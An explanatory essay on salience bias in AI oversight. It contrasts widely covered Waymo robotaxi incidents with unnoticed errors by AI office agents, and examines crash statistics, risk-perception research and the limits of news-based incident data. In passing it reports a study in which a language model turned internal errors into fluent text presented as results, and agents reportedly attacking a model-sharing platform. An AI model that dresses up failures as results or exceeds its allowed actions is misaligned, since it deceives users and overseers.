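# Salience bias in AI oversight: robotaxi crashes and unnoticed failures of AI agents

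## The claim that oversight follows visible accidents

Salience bias is the tendency to give an event more weight than the evidence warrants because it is vivid, recent or easy to picture. One complaint about AI oversight is that this bias leads journalists and regulators to concentrate on failures anyone can see, above all driverless taxi collisions, and to overlook the often unnoticed mistakes of AI software that does office work. If the complaint is right, some of the effort to make AI safe is misdirected.

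On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and a day later another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A Waymo spokesperson said the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The department still called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", and video of the encounter with the patrol cars spread widely on social media.

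In a hypothetical case, an insurance office has an AI agent copy figures from claim files into a ledger. The agent handles 2,000 records a working day and gets one figure wrong in every 400 records, or five a day and about 1,250 a year. Each wrong figure looks reasonable and is in the right column. Nobody checks the ledger against the files, because the office bought the agent to spare its staff that work. Some customers receive too little money and assume the amount is correct.

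The office is fictional, but research makes its agent believable. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on long editing jobs, using documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting. Each edit was paired with its reverse, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging the parts, so a faultless model would return the original and any difference counted as damage. After 20 edits, even the three best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, through errors that were sparse but severe. Giving four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code made the results slightly worse. The fictional agent is far more reliable than that. However, the test was hard, with no human stepping in between edits, and the paper dates from April 2026, so it does not cover the newest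 models. Results also varied a great deal with the kind of work, and 17 of the 19 models edited Python files without loss.

### Robotaxis, AI agents and quiet failures

A robotaxi is a taxi that operates with no human driver in the car. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, which means that within set areas or conditions the car does all the driving and nobody has to be ready to take over. Staff elsewhere can send a Waymo car advice when it needs help. A private car with Level 2 driver assistance can steer and brake, but the person behind the wheel must stay fully engaged.

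An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or deciding insurance claims, with limited human supervision. There is no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required four properties: the system makes consequential decisions without constant user input, pursues a broad goal over several steps, changes things in its environment, and adapts to new tasks. A robotaxi arguably has the first three but lacks the fourth, since it only drives. The fourth requirement would also exclude an agent that only processes insurance claims, which the broader definition includes.

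A quiet failure is a harmful error that goes undetected, or that somebody detects but does not trace to AI or does not disclose. If the ledger agent misspells a street name and the letter still arrives, the error is not a quiet failure because it did no harm. Quiet failures can happen in cars as well as in office software. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that its data may omit some crashes of cars with Level 2 driver assistance, because a manufacturer with limited data from its cars may never learn that the system was on. Robotaxis are easier to monitor than those cars because their operators record so much data, so the ease of monitoring them has little to do with their being cars.

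### Who oversees them, and with what powers

Three public bodies do most of the work on robotaxis in California, the state that has been the centre of testing.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, can demand information from manufacturers, investigate possible defects and see that unsafe vehicles are recalled. It does not depend on the news to learn of crashes. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the companies it names five days to report any crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, an air bag goes off or a vehicle is towed away, if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Most lesser crashes with property damage go into a monthly report. As of April 2025, a company that fails to report faces civil penalties of up to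 $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo cars to establish whether an earlier software fix had failed to stop them passing school buses with flashing red lights.

California's DMV licenses robotaxi services in the state, which NHTSA does not do. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, cover at least 50,000 miles at each stage for ordinary cars, and present a structured safety case before it may apply to run a commercial service. The department can limit the size of a fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. Since July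 2026 police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and if the company cannot fix the problem the department may "restrict, suspend, or revoke" its permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The department had earlier taken away both the commercial permit and the driverless testing permit of Cruise, another robotaxi company, according to a California State Assembly paper.

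Congress charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with establishing the probable cause of significant transport accidents and recommending how to prevent future ones. The board has no power to enforce safety rules, as Claims Journal (2026) noted when it began investigating Waymo's school-bus problem. It also investigates incidents without a collision. In one of the Austin incidents it is investigating, on January 12, 2026, six vehicles passed a stopped bus without a crash.

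Oversight of AI agents is much looser. An office agent needs no equivalent of a driverless permit, and its operator has no general duty to report each error. In the United States, much of the oversight is left to state attorneys general, who enforce consumer-protection and other general laws. They can investigate a company, demand documents and sue for penalties or a court order, usually after complaints or news reports. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a conspicuous failure in which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards").

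The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose models and can request information, evaluate a model and impose fines. National authorities supervise many of the systems that businesses build and use, and can order a dangerous one off the market. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, July 2026, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). An agent that only keeps a ledger might not count as high-risk.

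The remaining overseers are AI companies' own safety teams, which test models before release, monitor use, and can restrict or withdraw a product faster than any regulator. But they answer to the company whose product they are checking, and outsiders see little of their work. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from its underlying model, for only four of the 30.

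### What a crash leaves behind

A robotaxi crash produces evidence almost automatically. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes one in Santa Monica at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, roughly 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph school zone. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing quickly between stopped vehicles. A school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras recorded the crash. A Waymo employee in Michigan called 911, the car stayed at the scene until police arrived, and the girl reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an evaluation five days later. Investigators therefore had a place, a time, a victim and a vehicle log before anyone had to decide whether the crash was important.

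The ledger agent's error may come with none of these. It has no meaningful location, and nobody has a reason to look up when it happened. The agent's log, if the office keeps one, shows an ordinary entry. The customer who was short-changed does not know it. If an auditor finds the figure a year later, a clerk's typing mistake would explain it just as well. The agent's own output can make the error even harder to notice. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied silent failures in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs behind 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Wu considered the most dangerous class to be failures in which the language model turned an internal error into fluent, plausible text and delivered it to the user as if it were a result. This study of one system shows how a failure can get past both the tests and the reader, but not how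 common such failures are.

There are exceptions. A company will notice within minutes if an agent wipes its database. The freeway and school-bus incidents involved no collision, but officials acted on them because they happened in front of other people.

### The argument in five premises

The complaint comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Robotaxi crashes get more news coverage than their frequency and severity warrant.
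2. They get more regulatory action than is warranted.
3. Many failures of AI agents go unseen.
4. Those failures add up to more harm than robotaxi crashes do.
5. Attention to robotaxi crashes reduces attention to the failures of agents.

Therefore oversight is misallocated and should be corrected.

Each premise can fail separately, and the conclusion shrinks in a different way each time.

Even if news coverage is proportionate, regulators might still be overreacting, because NHTSA has a legal mandate to reduce traffic injuries and receives crash reports whether or not newspapers cover the crashes. Oversight could then be misallocated for reasons unrelated to salience bias, and more careful journalism would not fix it.

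If regulators are about as strict with robotaxis as they should be, there is no excess oversight to shift to AI agents. A car that drives into a work zone can kill a road worker even if it hit nobody this time, so barring robotaxis from freeways would have been ordinary prevention. That would leave a case for increasing oversight of agents without changing oversight of robotaxis.

If most agent failures do come to light, then either there are few of them or the authorities know about them and do little. In the second case, the remedy is enforcement or new law. In both cases, spending money to find hidden errors would mostly be a waste, because detection is not the problem.

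The premise about total harm is the hardest to establish, and the argument depends heavily on it. Many small errors can add up to little harm. If the 1,250 wrong entries in the invented office cost customers two dollars each, the year's damage is $2,500, but if one of them delays payment for someone's surgery, the harm could be much greater. The better hidden the failures are, the less anyone knows about the harm they do, so evidence that they go unnoticed doesn't show that the harm is large.

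Comparing rates also requires a measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or tasks completed. Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues that driving is the one field of AI where the lack of such a measure is largely not a problem, because regulators can divide crashes by miles. Nobody tracks how many hiring decisions AI shapes, he notes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026). His claim about driving slightly overstates what the federal crash data offer, since NHTSA's order does not require companies to report their mileage, though California's new rules do. If the unseen harm proved small, the present allocation of oversight could be roughly right even with lopsided news coverage. There would still be a case for checking samples of agents' work, because the size of the harm is a guess until someone does.

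Finally, attention to robotaxi crashes may not reduce attention to AI agents. NHTSA regulates motor vehicles and could not send its investigators to audit an insurance ledger. Legislators and newspapers can shift their attention more easily, but a frightening crash might also build support for AI rules in general. If the two don't compete, then overseeing robotaxis too much and agents too little are at most separate mistakes, and cutting back on robotaxi oversight would free up little for agents.

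Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion follows only if moving effort towards agents would prevent more harm than it lets through. The largest harm is not always the easiest for oversight to reduce. One software update can reach a whole fleet of robotaxis. Waymo's December 2025 recall covered more than 3,000 cars, though NHTSA is now asking whether it worked. By contrast, small errors by agents, scattered across thousands of offices, could cost more to find than they do in damage.

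## What salience bias is and what proportionate attention would mean

Testing whether robotaxi crashes get too much coverage and regulation requires an explanation of how vividness distorts judgement and a standard for how much attention an event deserves. Psychologists have explained much of the distortion. The standard is harder to find, because a rare event can deserve a lot of attention for reasons unrelated to bias.

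### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

People often have no figures on how common something is, so they judge by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability*. It usually works, since common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event easy to recall.

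In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in the middle. In another version of the study, offering money for accuracy made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that many readers would have felt that an accident was more likely just after passing an overturned car, but they offered this as a familiar experience and did not test it.

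Salience bias is broader than misjudging how often something happens. Somebody can know how many robotaxi crashes there were last year and still give the latest one too much weight after watching the video. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, treat the pull of vivid information as closely related to the availability heuristic but independent of it. Good statistics should correct a wrong estimate of frequency, but they may do less for a person who already has the right estimate and ignores it.

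Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for errors of this kind in people's beliefs about causes of death. In one experiment, they told each participant the yearly number of US deaths from either car accidents or electrocution, then asked them to estimate the number for 40 other causes. Participants judged accidents to be about as deadly as disease, which killed 15 times as many people. They thought floods killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed nine times as many. On average, those given the car-accident figure estimated that tornadoes killed 688 people a year and diabetes killed 2,138. The true figures were about 90 and 39,000.

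Part of this error was participants' general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, regardless of how dramatic the causes were. They also tended to rate sensational causes too high and what the researchers called "quiet killers" too low. So overestimating a rare hazard such as a robotaxi crash doesn't by itself show that vivid coverage misled people.

The researchers still suspected newspapers. Over 184 days of a local Oregon paper, they found no reports of deaths from diabetes or breast cancer, and 9.6 times as many reported homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. They also tried warning people. One group read an explanation, with worked examples, of how publicity and memorable cases distort estimates, then tried to improve on earlier participants' answers. On average, 53.8% of that group got closer to the truth on each question, compared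 with 52.4% of a group that had no explanation.

Later work supports the finding about newspapers much better than the finding about people. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had also measured both media coverage and people's estimates. In all three datasets, the media gave dramatic causes of death too much space. But people overestimated dramatic causes, relative to undramatic ones, only in the 1978 data. The combined data were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to people's errors than if it did. The number of cases people knew of among their friends, family and acquaintances was a better guide to their estimates.

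Pachur infers that people can discount what they have seen only in the media. If so, lopsided coverage is weak evidence that the public misjudges risks. This may not fully apply to robotaxis, because few people know anyone who has been hit by one, so they have little besides the news to go on. The finding also concerns estimates of how many people die, and Pachur allows that coverage may still affect how much people worry and which problems reach the public agenda.

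### Dread and signal value

Paul Slovic, one of the 1978 researchers, later studied why people fear some hazards much more than their death tolls would suggest. *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported that people's ratings of dozens of hazards varied mainly along two dimensions. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair in whom they hurt. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts tended instead to rate risk by expected deaths per year.

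Slovic also argued that an accident can matter because of what people think it reveals about the future. A train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little alarm beyond their families, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if people see it as a warning of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) built a wider framework in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why risks that experts consider minor so often provoke strong public concern.

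An event's signal value is what it reveals about future risk, beyond the damage it did. It can be a good reason to pay attention to the event. When Waymo's cars drove into the closure on Route 101, they hit nobody, but the incident was evidence that the software could mishandle a construction site. Other cars in the fleet were running similar software. A repeat of a known failure usually reveals less, unless the company thought it had fixed the problem, so a robotaxi passing another stopped school bus could be more informative after a recall than before it.

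How alarming an event looks is a poor measure of how informative it is. Once engineers have the car's log, they may learn nothing new from a bystander's video of the same incident, even if ten million people have watched it.

### How one event becomes a public alarm

Kuran and Sunstein describe the availability cascade, in which public statements about a hazard make it seem more serious and so prompt more statements. Such cascades help explain why a whole society focuses on one hazard and ignores another, which the psychology of individuals cannot fully explain.

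Suppose a video shows a robotaxi nearly hitting a cyclist, and a few people respond by calling the cars dangerous. Others, who have no information of their own, take those opinions as evidence. This is an informational cascade, and joining one is not irrational. Soon the view is common enough that people who disagree risk disapproval. A city councillor who privately thinks the cars are safer than human drivers may say nothing, or even join in, to avoid looking callous. Kuran and Sunstein call this a reputational cascade. Each new statement or story also gives people another example to remember, which makes the danger seem more common and prompts more statements. In the end nearly everyone may express the same view, though few have examined the evidence.

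Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs", and find them in business and government as well as among activists. Companies that want limits on lawsuits, for example, publicise unusually large awards of damages. Kuran and Sunstein do not regard all such campaigns as harmful, since some have forced governments to face long-neglected problems. People also can't tell from the amount of alarm whether it is justified. Nuclear power was widely accepted in France but feared in the United States, and Kuran and Sunstein suggest cascades as one explanation for how similar countries can differ so much over the same risk.

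A cascade usually starts with a striking event, and people are unlikely to share news of a wrong figure in an insurance ledger. If the hidden harm from agents is large, the public will therefore be slow to demand action on it.

### Reasons for unequal attention that are not bias

Some hazards deserve more attention than their death tolls alone would justify. Kuran and Sunstein separate errors about the size of a risk from the qualities that make people less willing to accept it, such as danger to children or a lack of personal control. Three reactions to such qualities are easy to confuse with salience bias.

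Dread is a response to how terrible an outcome would be, and a person can dread a reactor accident while knowing how rare such accidents are. Dread becomes an error when people focus on the worst case and disregard how likely it is. Sunstein (2004), in *Fear and Liberty*, calls this error probability neglect and distinguishes it from availability. Statistics can help tell the two errors apart. Learning that an event is rare should reduce the worry of someone misled by availability, but it will not reassure someone who neglects probability, because that person's worry never depended on how likely the event was.

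People also care more about a particular person than about an unnamed member of a group. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists a known victim as a source of fear, separate from awareness of a risk through the news. The nine-year-old whom a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica is a particular child, while nobody has identified or even counted the underpaid customers of the invented insurance office. Special concern for a known victim makes good sense when that person still needs rescue or compensation. It is harder to defend as a guide to prevention, because nobody can know who the next victim will be.

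People may also have a considered preference for avoiding imposed risks. A society may reasonably spend more to prevent the death of a pedestrian, who never agreed to share the street with driverless cars, than the death of a motorcyclist, who chose a dangerous way to travel. The preference counts as considered only if people still hold it after reflection and apply it in similar cases. Applied consistently, it gives little reason to put robotaxis ahead of agents, because the insurance customers did not agree to have software handle their claims either and may not even know that it does.

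### What attention should be proportionate to

One possible standard is frequency, so that failures that happen twice as often get twice the attention. Failures are easy to count once detected, but this standard gives a misspelled street name as much weight as a death. An agent that made a million trivial errors would take up nearly all of an overseer's time.

Total harm corrects for this by weighting each failure by how bad it is. But it needs a common unit for injuries, lost money and delayed medical treatment, and people disagree about how to convert one into another. Even with an agreed unit, it measures the size of a problem but not whether anyone can do much about it.

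A regulator with one more inspector to assign needs to know how much harm that inspector would prevent in each place. Harm prevented per unit of effort is therefore the standard that best fits the purpose of oversight. It is harder to estimate than total harm because it requires a forecast of what would happen with and without the extra inspector.

Sometimes effort is best spent on gathering information. Imagine a 10% chance that a certain type of office agent does 1,000 units of harm a year, and a 90% chance that it does none. A new rule would prevent all the harm but cost businesses the equivalent of 200 units a year. With only this information, a regulator should not impose the rule, because on average it would prevent 100 units of harm and cost 200. Now suppose an audit would show for certain whether the agent is harmful. The regulator could then impose the rule only if it is, for a net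 gain of 800 units a year, and lose nothing if it isn't. The average gain is 80 units for each year the rule would run, so the audit would be worth doing if it cost less than that. It would be worth nothing by this measure if no possible result could change the regulator's decision.

When overseers decide where to direct effort, they should count both the harm it would avert directly and the information it would produce, since that information can help avert harm later. Journalists have a different job, which includes reporting what is new, so nobody should expect a newspaper to allocate coverage the way a regulator would allocate inspectors.

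### The attention ratio

Complaints about lopsided attention nevertheless tend to use total harm, because it is the easiest of the serious standards to put figures on. The attention ratio expresses the comparison as one number:

**attention ratio = (attention to one harm ÷ attention to all the harms compared) ÷ (amount of that harm ÷ amount of all the harms compared)**

A ratio of 1 means that a hazard's share of attention equals its share of the total harm. If robotaxis received 30% of the coverage of AI failures and caused 10% of the harm, to use invented figures, their ratio would be 3. Adding another hazard to the comparison multiplies all the existing ratios by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same.

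Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes that together accounted for 76% of US deaths in 2023 with that year's articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage, a combined ratio of about one eighth. In the *New York Times*, homicide had a ratio of 43 and terrorism had one of more than 18,000. The three outlets differed surprisingly little, despite their politics.

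Only 16 people died from terrorism in the United States that year, so a single larger attack could have drastically lowered the terrorism ratio. Acisu (2025) explains in a methodology note that the article count included coverage of terrorism in conflicts, while the death count included only American deaths. Coverage of Hamas's attack on Israel that October could therefore raise the ratio without adding to the death count. The broad pattern is more reliable than this ratio, because Acisu found similar shares of coverage when running the same searches on more than 200 US news sources.

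Our World in Data concedes that a newspaper that covered causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill would be dull and soon out of business, and it does not argue for such coverage. It worries that readers will mistake the news for a representative sample of what happens in the world. It cites a survey in which 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. This is consistent with that worry, but people who are already afraid, or who live where crime is high, may also follow crime news more closely.

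The attention ratio can mislead a regulator about where to add inspectors. Suppose problems A and B have 50 inspectors each, and A causes 10 units of harm a year while B causes 1,000. A has half the inspectors and about 1% of the harm, so its ratio is roughly 50, while B's is about 0.5. A looks heavily over-inspected, but the next inspector should still go to A if one more would prevent 2 units of harm there and only 1 in B, perhaps because B's failures are scattered and hard to find. Five added inspectors preventing 2 units each would eliminate A's harm, so the regulator would have to compare the two problems again after each appointment.

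A high ratio can also result from effective oversight. If A would cause 500 units of harm without its inspectors, it causes only 10 because of the attention that looks excessive. Any comparison that counts only the remaining harm will make effective oversight look wasteful.

### Risks that can grow suddenly

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events, objects to judging attention by past deaths. He was criticizing an earlier Our World in Data study that compared causes of death with coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. According to UnHerd, Taleb divides risks between two imaginary countries. Bathtub drownings belong to "Mediocristan", where even a very bad year is much like any other. Terrorism belongs to "Extremistan", where one event can outweigh everything before it and set off wars that kill far more people than the attack did. Taleb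 called people who ignore the difference "naive empiricists".

Arithmetic supports Taleb's argument. Suppose a hazard does 10 units of harm in most years, but has a 1% chance each year of doing 100,000. Its expected harm is about 1,010 units a year, roughly a hundred times the harm in a typical year. But there is an 82% chance that 20 years of records would contain no disaster. Anyone who calculated the attention ratio from those records would probably conclude that the hazard was getting far too much attention.

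The best reply is to keep the comparison but replace past harm with expected harm, including the small chance of disaster. That can lower a high ratio, but someone still has to justify the size of the adjustment. At 2023 levels of coverage, terrorism's ratio in the *New York Times* would fall to 1 only if its expected toll were more than 300,000 American deaths a year. Counting the wars that might follow an attack would lower the number of direct deaths needed, but the gap is very large.

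UnHerd adds that the public may have an instinct for risks that could turn into catastrophes, and that the media then amplify it. The 1978 results don't fit this explanation well, because tornadoes were the eighth most reported cause of death in the Oregon newspaper even though they don't escalate into something like a civil war. The objection also doesn't clearly favour paying more attention to robotaxis than to agents. A faulty update could affect thousands of robotaxis at once, but a fault in a widely used language model could affect agents in many thousands of offices and might take much longer to notice.

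### A test for bias

A high ratio cannot establish salience bias, because unequal attention can be justified in many ways. A more direct test is to ask whether the attention would change if the same facts were presented less vividly. Suppose there had been no video of the Route 101 incident and no public reaction, and California's officials had learned of it from a written report that gave the cars' speeds and positions, how close any workers were and how likely a repeat was. If the officials would still have barred Waymo from the freeways, vividness did not drive their decision. If they would have taken no action after reading the report, vividness probably did drive it.

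The test works only if the facts stay the same. Video often contains information that a short summary leaves out, and if a decision changes because the summary omitted a near miss, the change is not evidence of bias. Dread, consent and signal value should still influence the decision when the presentation changes, because they depend on what happened and what could happen next. Concern for an identifiable victim is harder to handle. The written report should say that a child was hurt but leave out her photograph, and people will disagree about whether it should include her name.

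Nobody can rerun a real decision without the video, but researchers could give randomly chosen officials either the footage or an equally complete written account and compare how they respond. They could also compare responses to real incidents of similar severity, some of which a bystander happened to film.

If the two responses differed, that would show that presentation mattered, but not which response was better. An insurance regulator might not act on a dry report of the ledger agent's errors, but might order an audit after an interview with a customer whose surgery the error delayed, even though the audit was worth doing all along. Deciding whether the vivid version drew too much attention or the dry one too little requires estimating how much harm the extra attention would prevent.

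## Do robotaxi crashes get more coverage than their frequency warrants?

Answering this question requires knowing how often robotaxis crash and how much coverage those crashes get. Researchers have plenty of data on crash frequency, at least for Waymo, but very little on coverage.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

The best independent estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The main difficulty was that the two groups report crashes differently. Until June 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, and one report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. More than half of human drivers'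 crashes are never reported to the police.

The researchers read the companies' account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They started with 1,692 federal records from all companies with Level 4 cars. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash. Of the remaining 736, they judged 159 (22%) to be reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving themselves, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with injuries, the rates were 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers.

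Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for humans. But Waymo had only two crashes there, in a little over half a million miles, and one fewer would have put it at about half the human rate. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was also 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes, so neither result means much by itself.

The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They also checked the federal records for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest, so their sorting seems sensible.

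Waymo's own analysis covers much more driving, 271.3 million miles through June 2026, and adds Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. In Austin, where it has now driven 21 million miles, its injury-crash rate was 84% below human drivers' rate. The company has an obvious interest in these results, but it takes its crash data from the federal reports and publishes the data for others to check.

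Waymo's injury-crash rate for human drivers, 3.77, is about two and a half times the IIHS figure of 1.49, partly because Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and crowded districts tend to have more crashes. Waymo's cars have a rate of 0.67, which is 82% below Waymo's human rate and 55% below the IIHS figure. The IIHS comparison is biased against Waymo, because the 0.67 includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police.

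### What the critics dispute

It is too early to conclude much about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports, and assumed that none had gone unreported because the media would have noticed. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have about 1.1 involvements in their 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six. Waymo says it still has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference, and it publishes no separate rate for deaths.

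The notes to *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) list several other objections from Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety. One is that robotaxis drive some of their miles with nobody inside, when there is no passenger to injure. This does have an effect, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. But a Waymo car's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in it, and Waymo's rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed is also 82% below the human rate. Koopman's objection about software is harder to answer, because Waymo's record comes partly from older versions and does not prove that the cars will be safe in new cities or in much larger numbers.

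Critics also question which human drivers robotaxis should be compared with. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than that does not make a robotaxi "safe". Someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber would want a comparison with professional drivers. Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire fleet and concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, quotes this finding and calls it wrong. Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes with serious injury or death in 271 million miles, so a few cases could change any comparison with a fleet that also has few serious crashes.

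A critic quoted by Northeastern Global News (2025) accepted that Waymo's cars seem no deadlier than human-driven ones but thought it "a leap" to call them safer. That was a fair description of the evidence on deaths, but it understates the evidence on injuries. When the journalist David Zipper questioned the safety of self-driving cars in general, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objected to judging Waymo together with other companies. The objection is sound, and it also means that Waymo's record is not evidence that other companies' cars are safe. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in the IIHS study, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than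 people* (2026).

These disputes matter much less for whether coverage is proportionate to crashes than for whether robotaxis are safe. In the four areas that IIHS studied, human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crash involvements and Waymo's driverless cars had 64. Proportionate coverage would be one story about a Waymo crash for every 14,000 about human drivers' crashes. Even if Waymo's crash rate were two or three times higher, modest coverage would still exceed what frequency alone would justify. The comparison excludes incidents without a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus.

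### News reports against mandatory records

Newspapers cannot cover every crash, but their coverage might still rise and fall with the number of crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers compile mostly from news reports. The database had 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, which had drawn 565 reports in total. The study compared the monthly number of incidents with the number of collisions that companies reported to California's DMV. State law requires a report within ten days of any collision, so press interest should not affect that count.

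The news-based database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, so official collisions accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in news-based incidents. Journalists may take a while to report a crash, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

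They also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, once from the news-based series and once from the official one. The two gave the same answer in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, divides the gain over chance by the largest gain possible:

**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

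In Cruise's case, the news-based measure of risk did not follow the official collision record. In October 2023 one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations. Its officially recorded collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The news-based measure, however, was higher on average in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but a reader who relied on the news database could not have told that collisions had nearly stopped.

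### Weaknesses of the comparison

Some of the mismatch between the two series must come from comparing different populations of cars. The 75 incidents include events outside California and crashes of Teslas, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising. One incident, from May 2021, was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, rather than a crash. Abraham and colleagues remove the Teslas later in the paper but do not report the correlation without them.

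The paper also contradicts itself in two places. It gives the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span 74 months. It also gives the lowest monthly number of official collisions as zero, then states that every month had at least one. These may be errors in the writing rather than the calculation, but until someone reruns the analysis, there is little reason to trust the correlation to three decimal places.

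California's collision reports are a poor standard for what newspapers should cover, because so many of them concern trivial damage. Teoh and colleagues examined federal reports, which had a similarly low threshold, and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of the incidents to the police. A newspaper could rightly cover every serious crash and ignore every scratched bumper, and its monthly number of crash stories could still correlate weakly with the DMV's monthly number of collision reports. A fairer test would use only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

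Small monthly counts would weaken the correlation even if the press had no bias. Suppose there are ten collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and each has a 7% chance of entering the database, regardless of how dramatic it is. The expected correlation between the monthly totals would be only about 0.39, because chance would affect the database totals more than changes in the number of collisions would. The actual correlation is well below that, but it should be compared with roughly 0.39 rather than 1.

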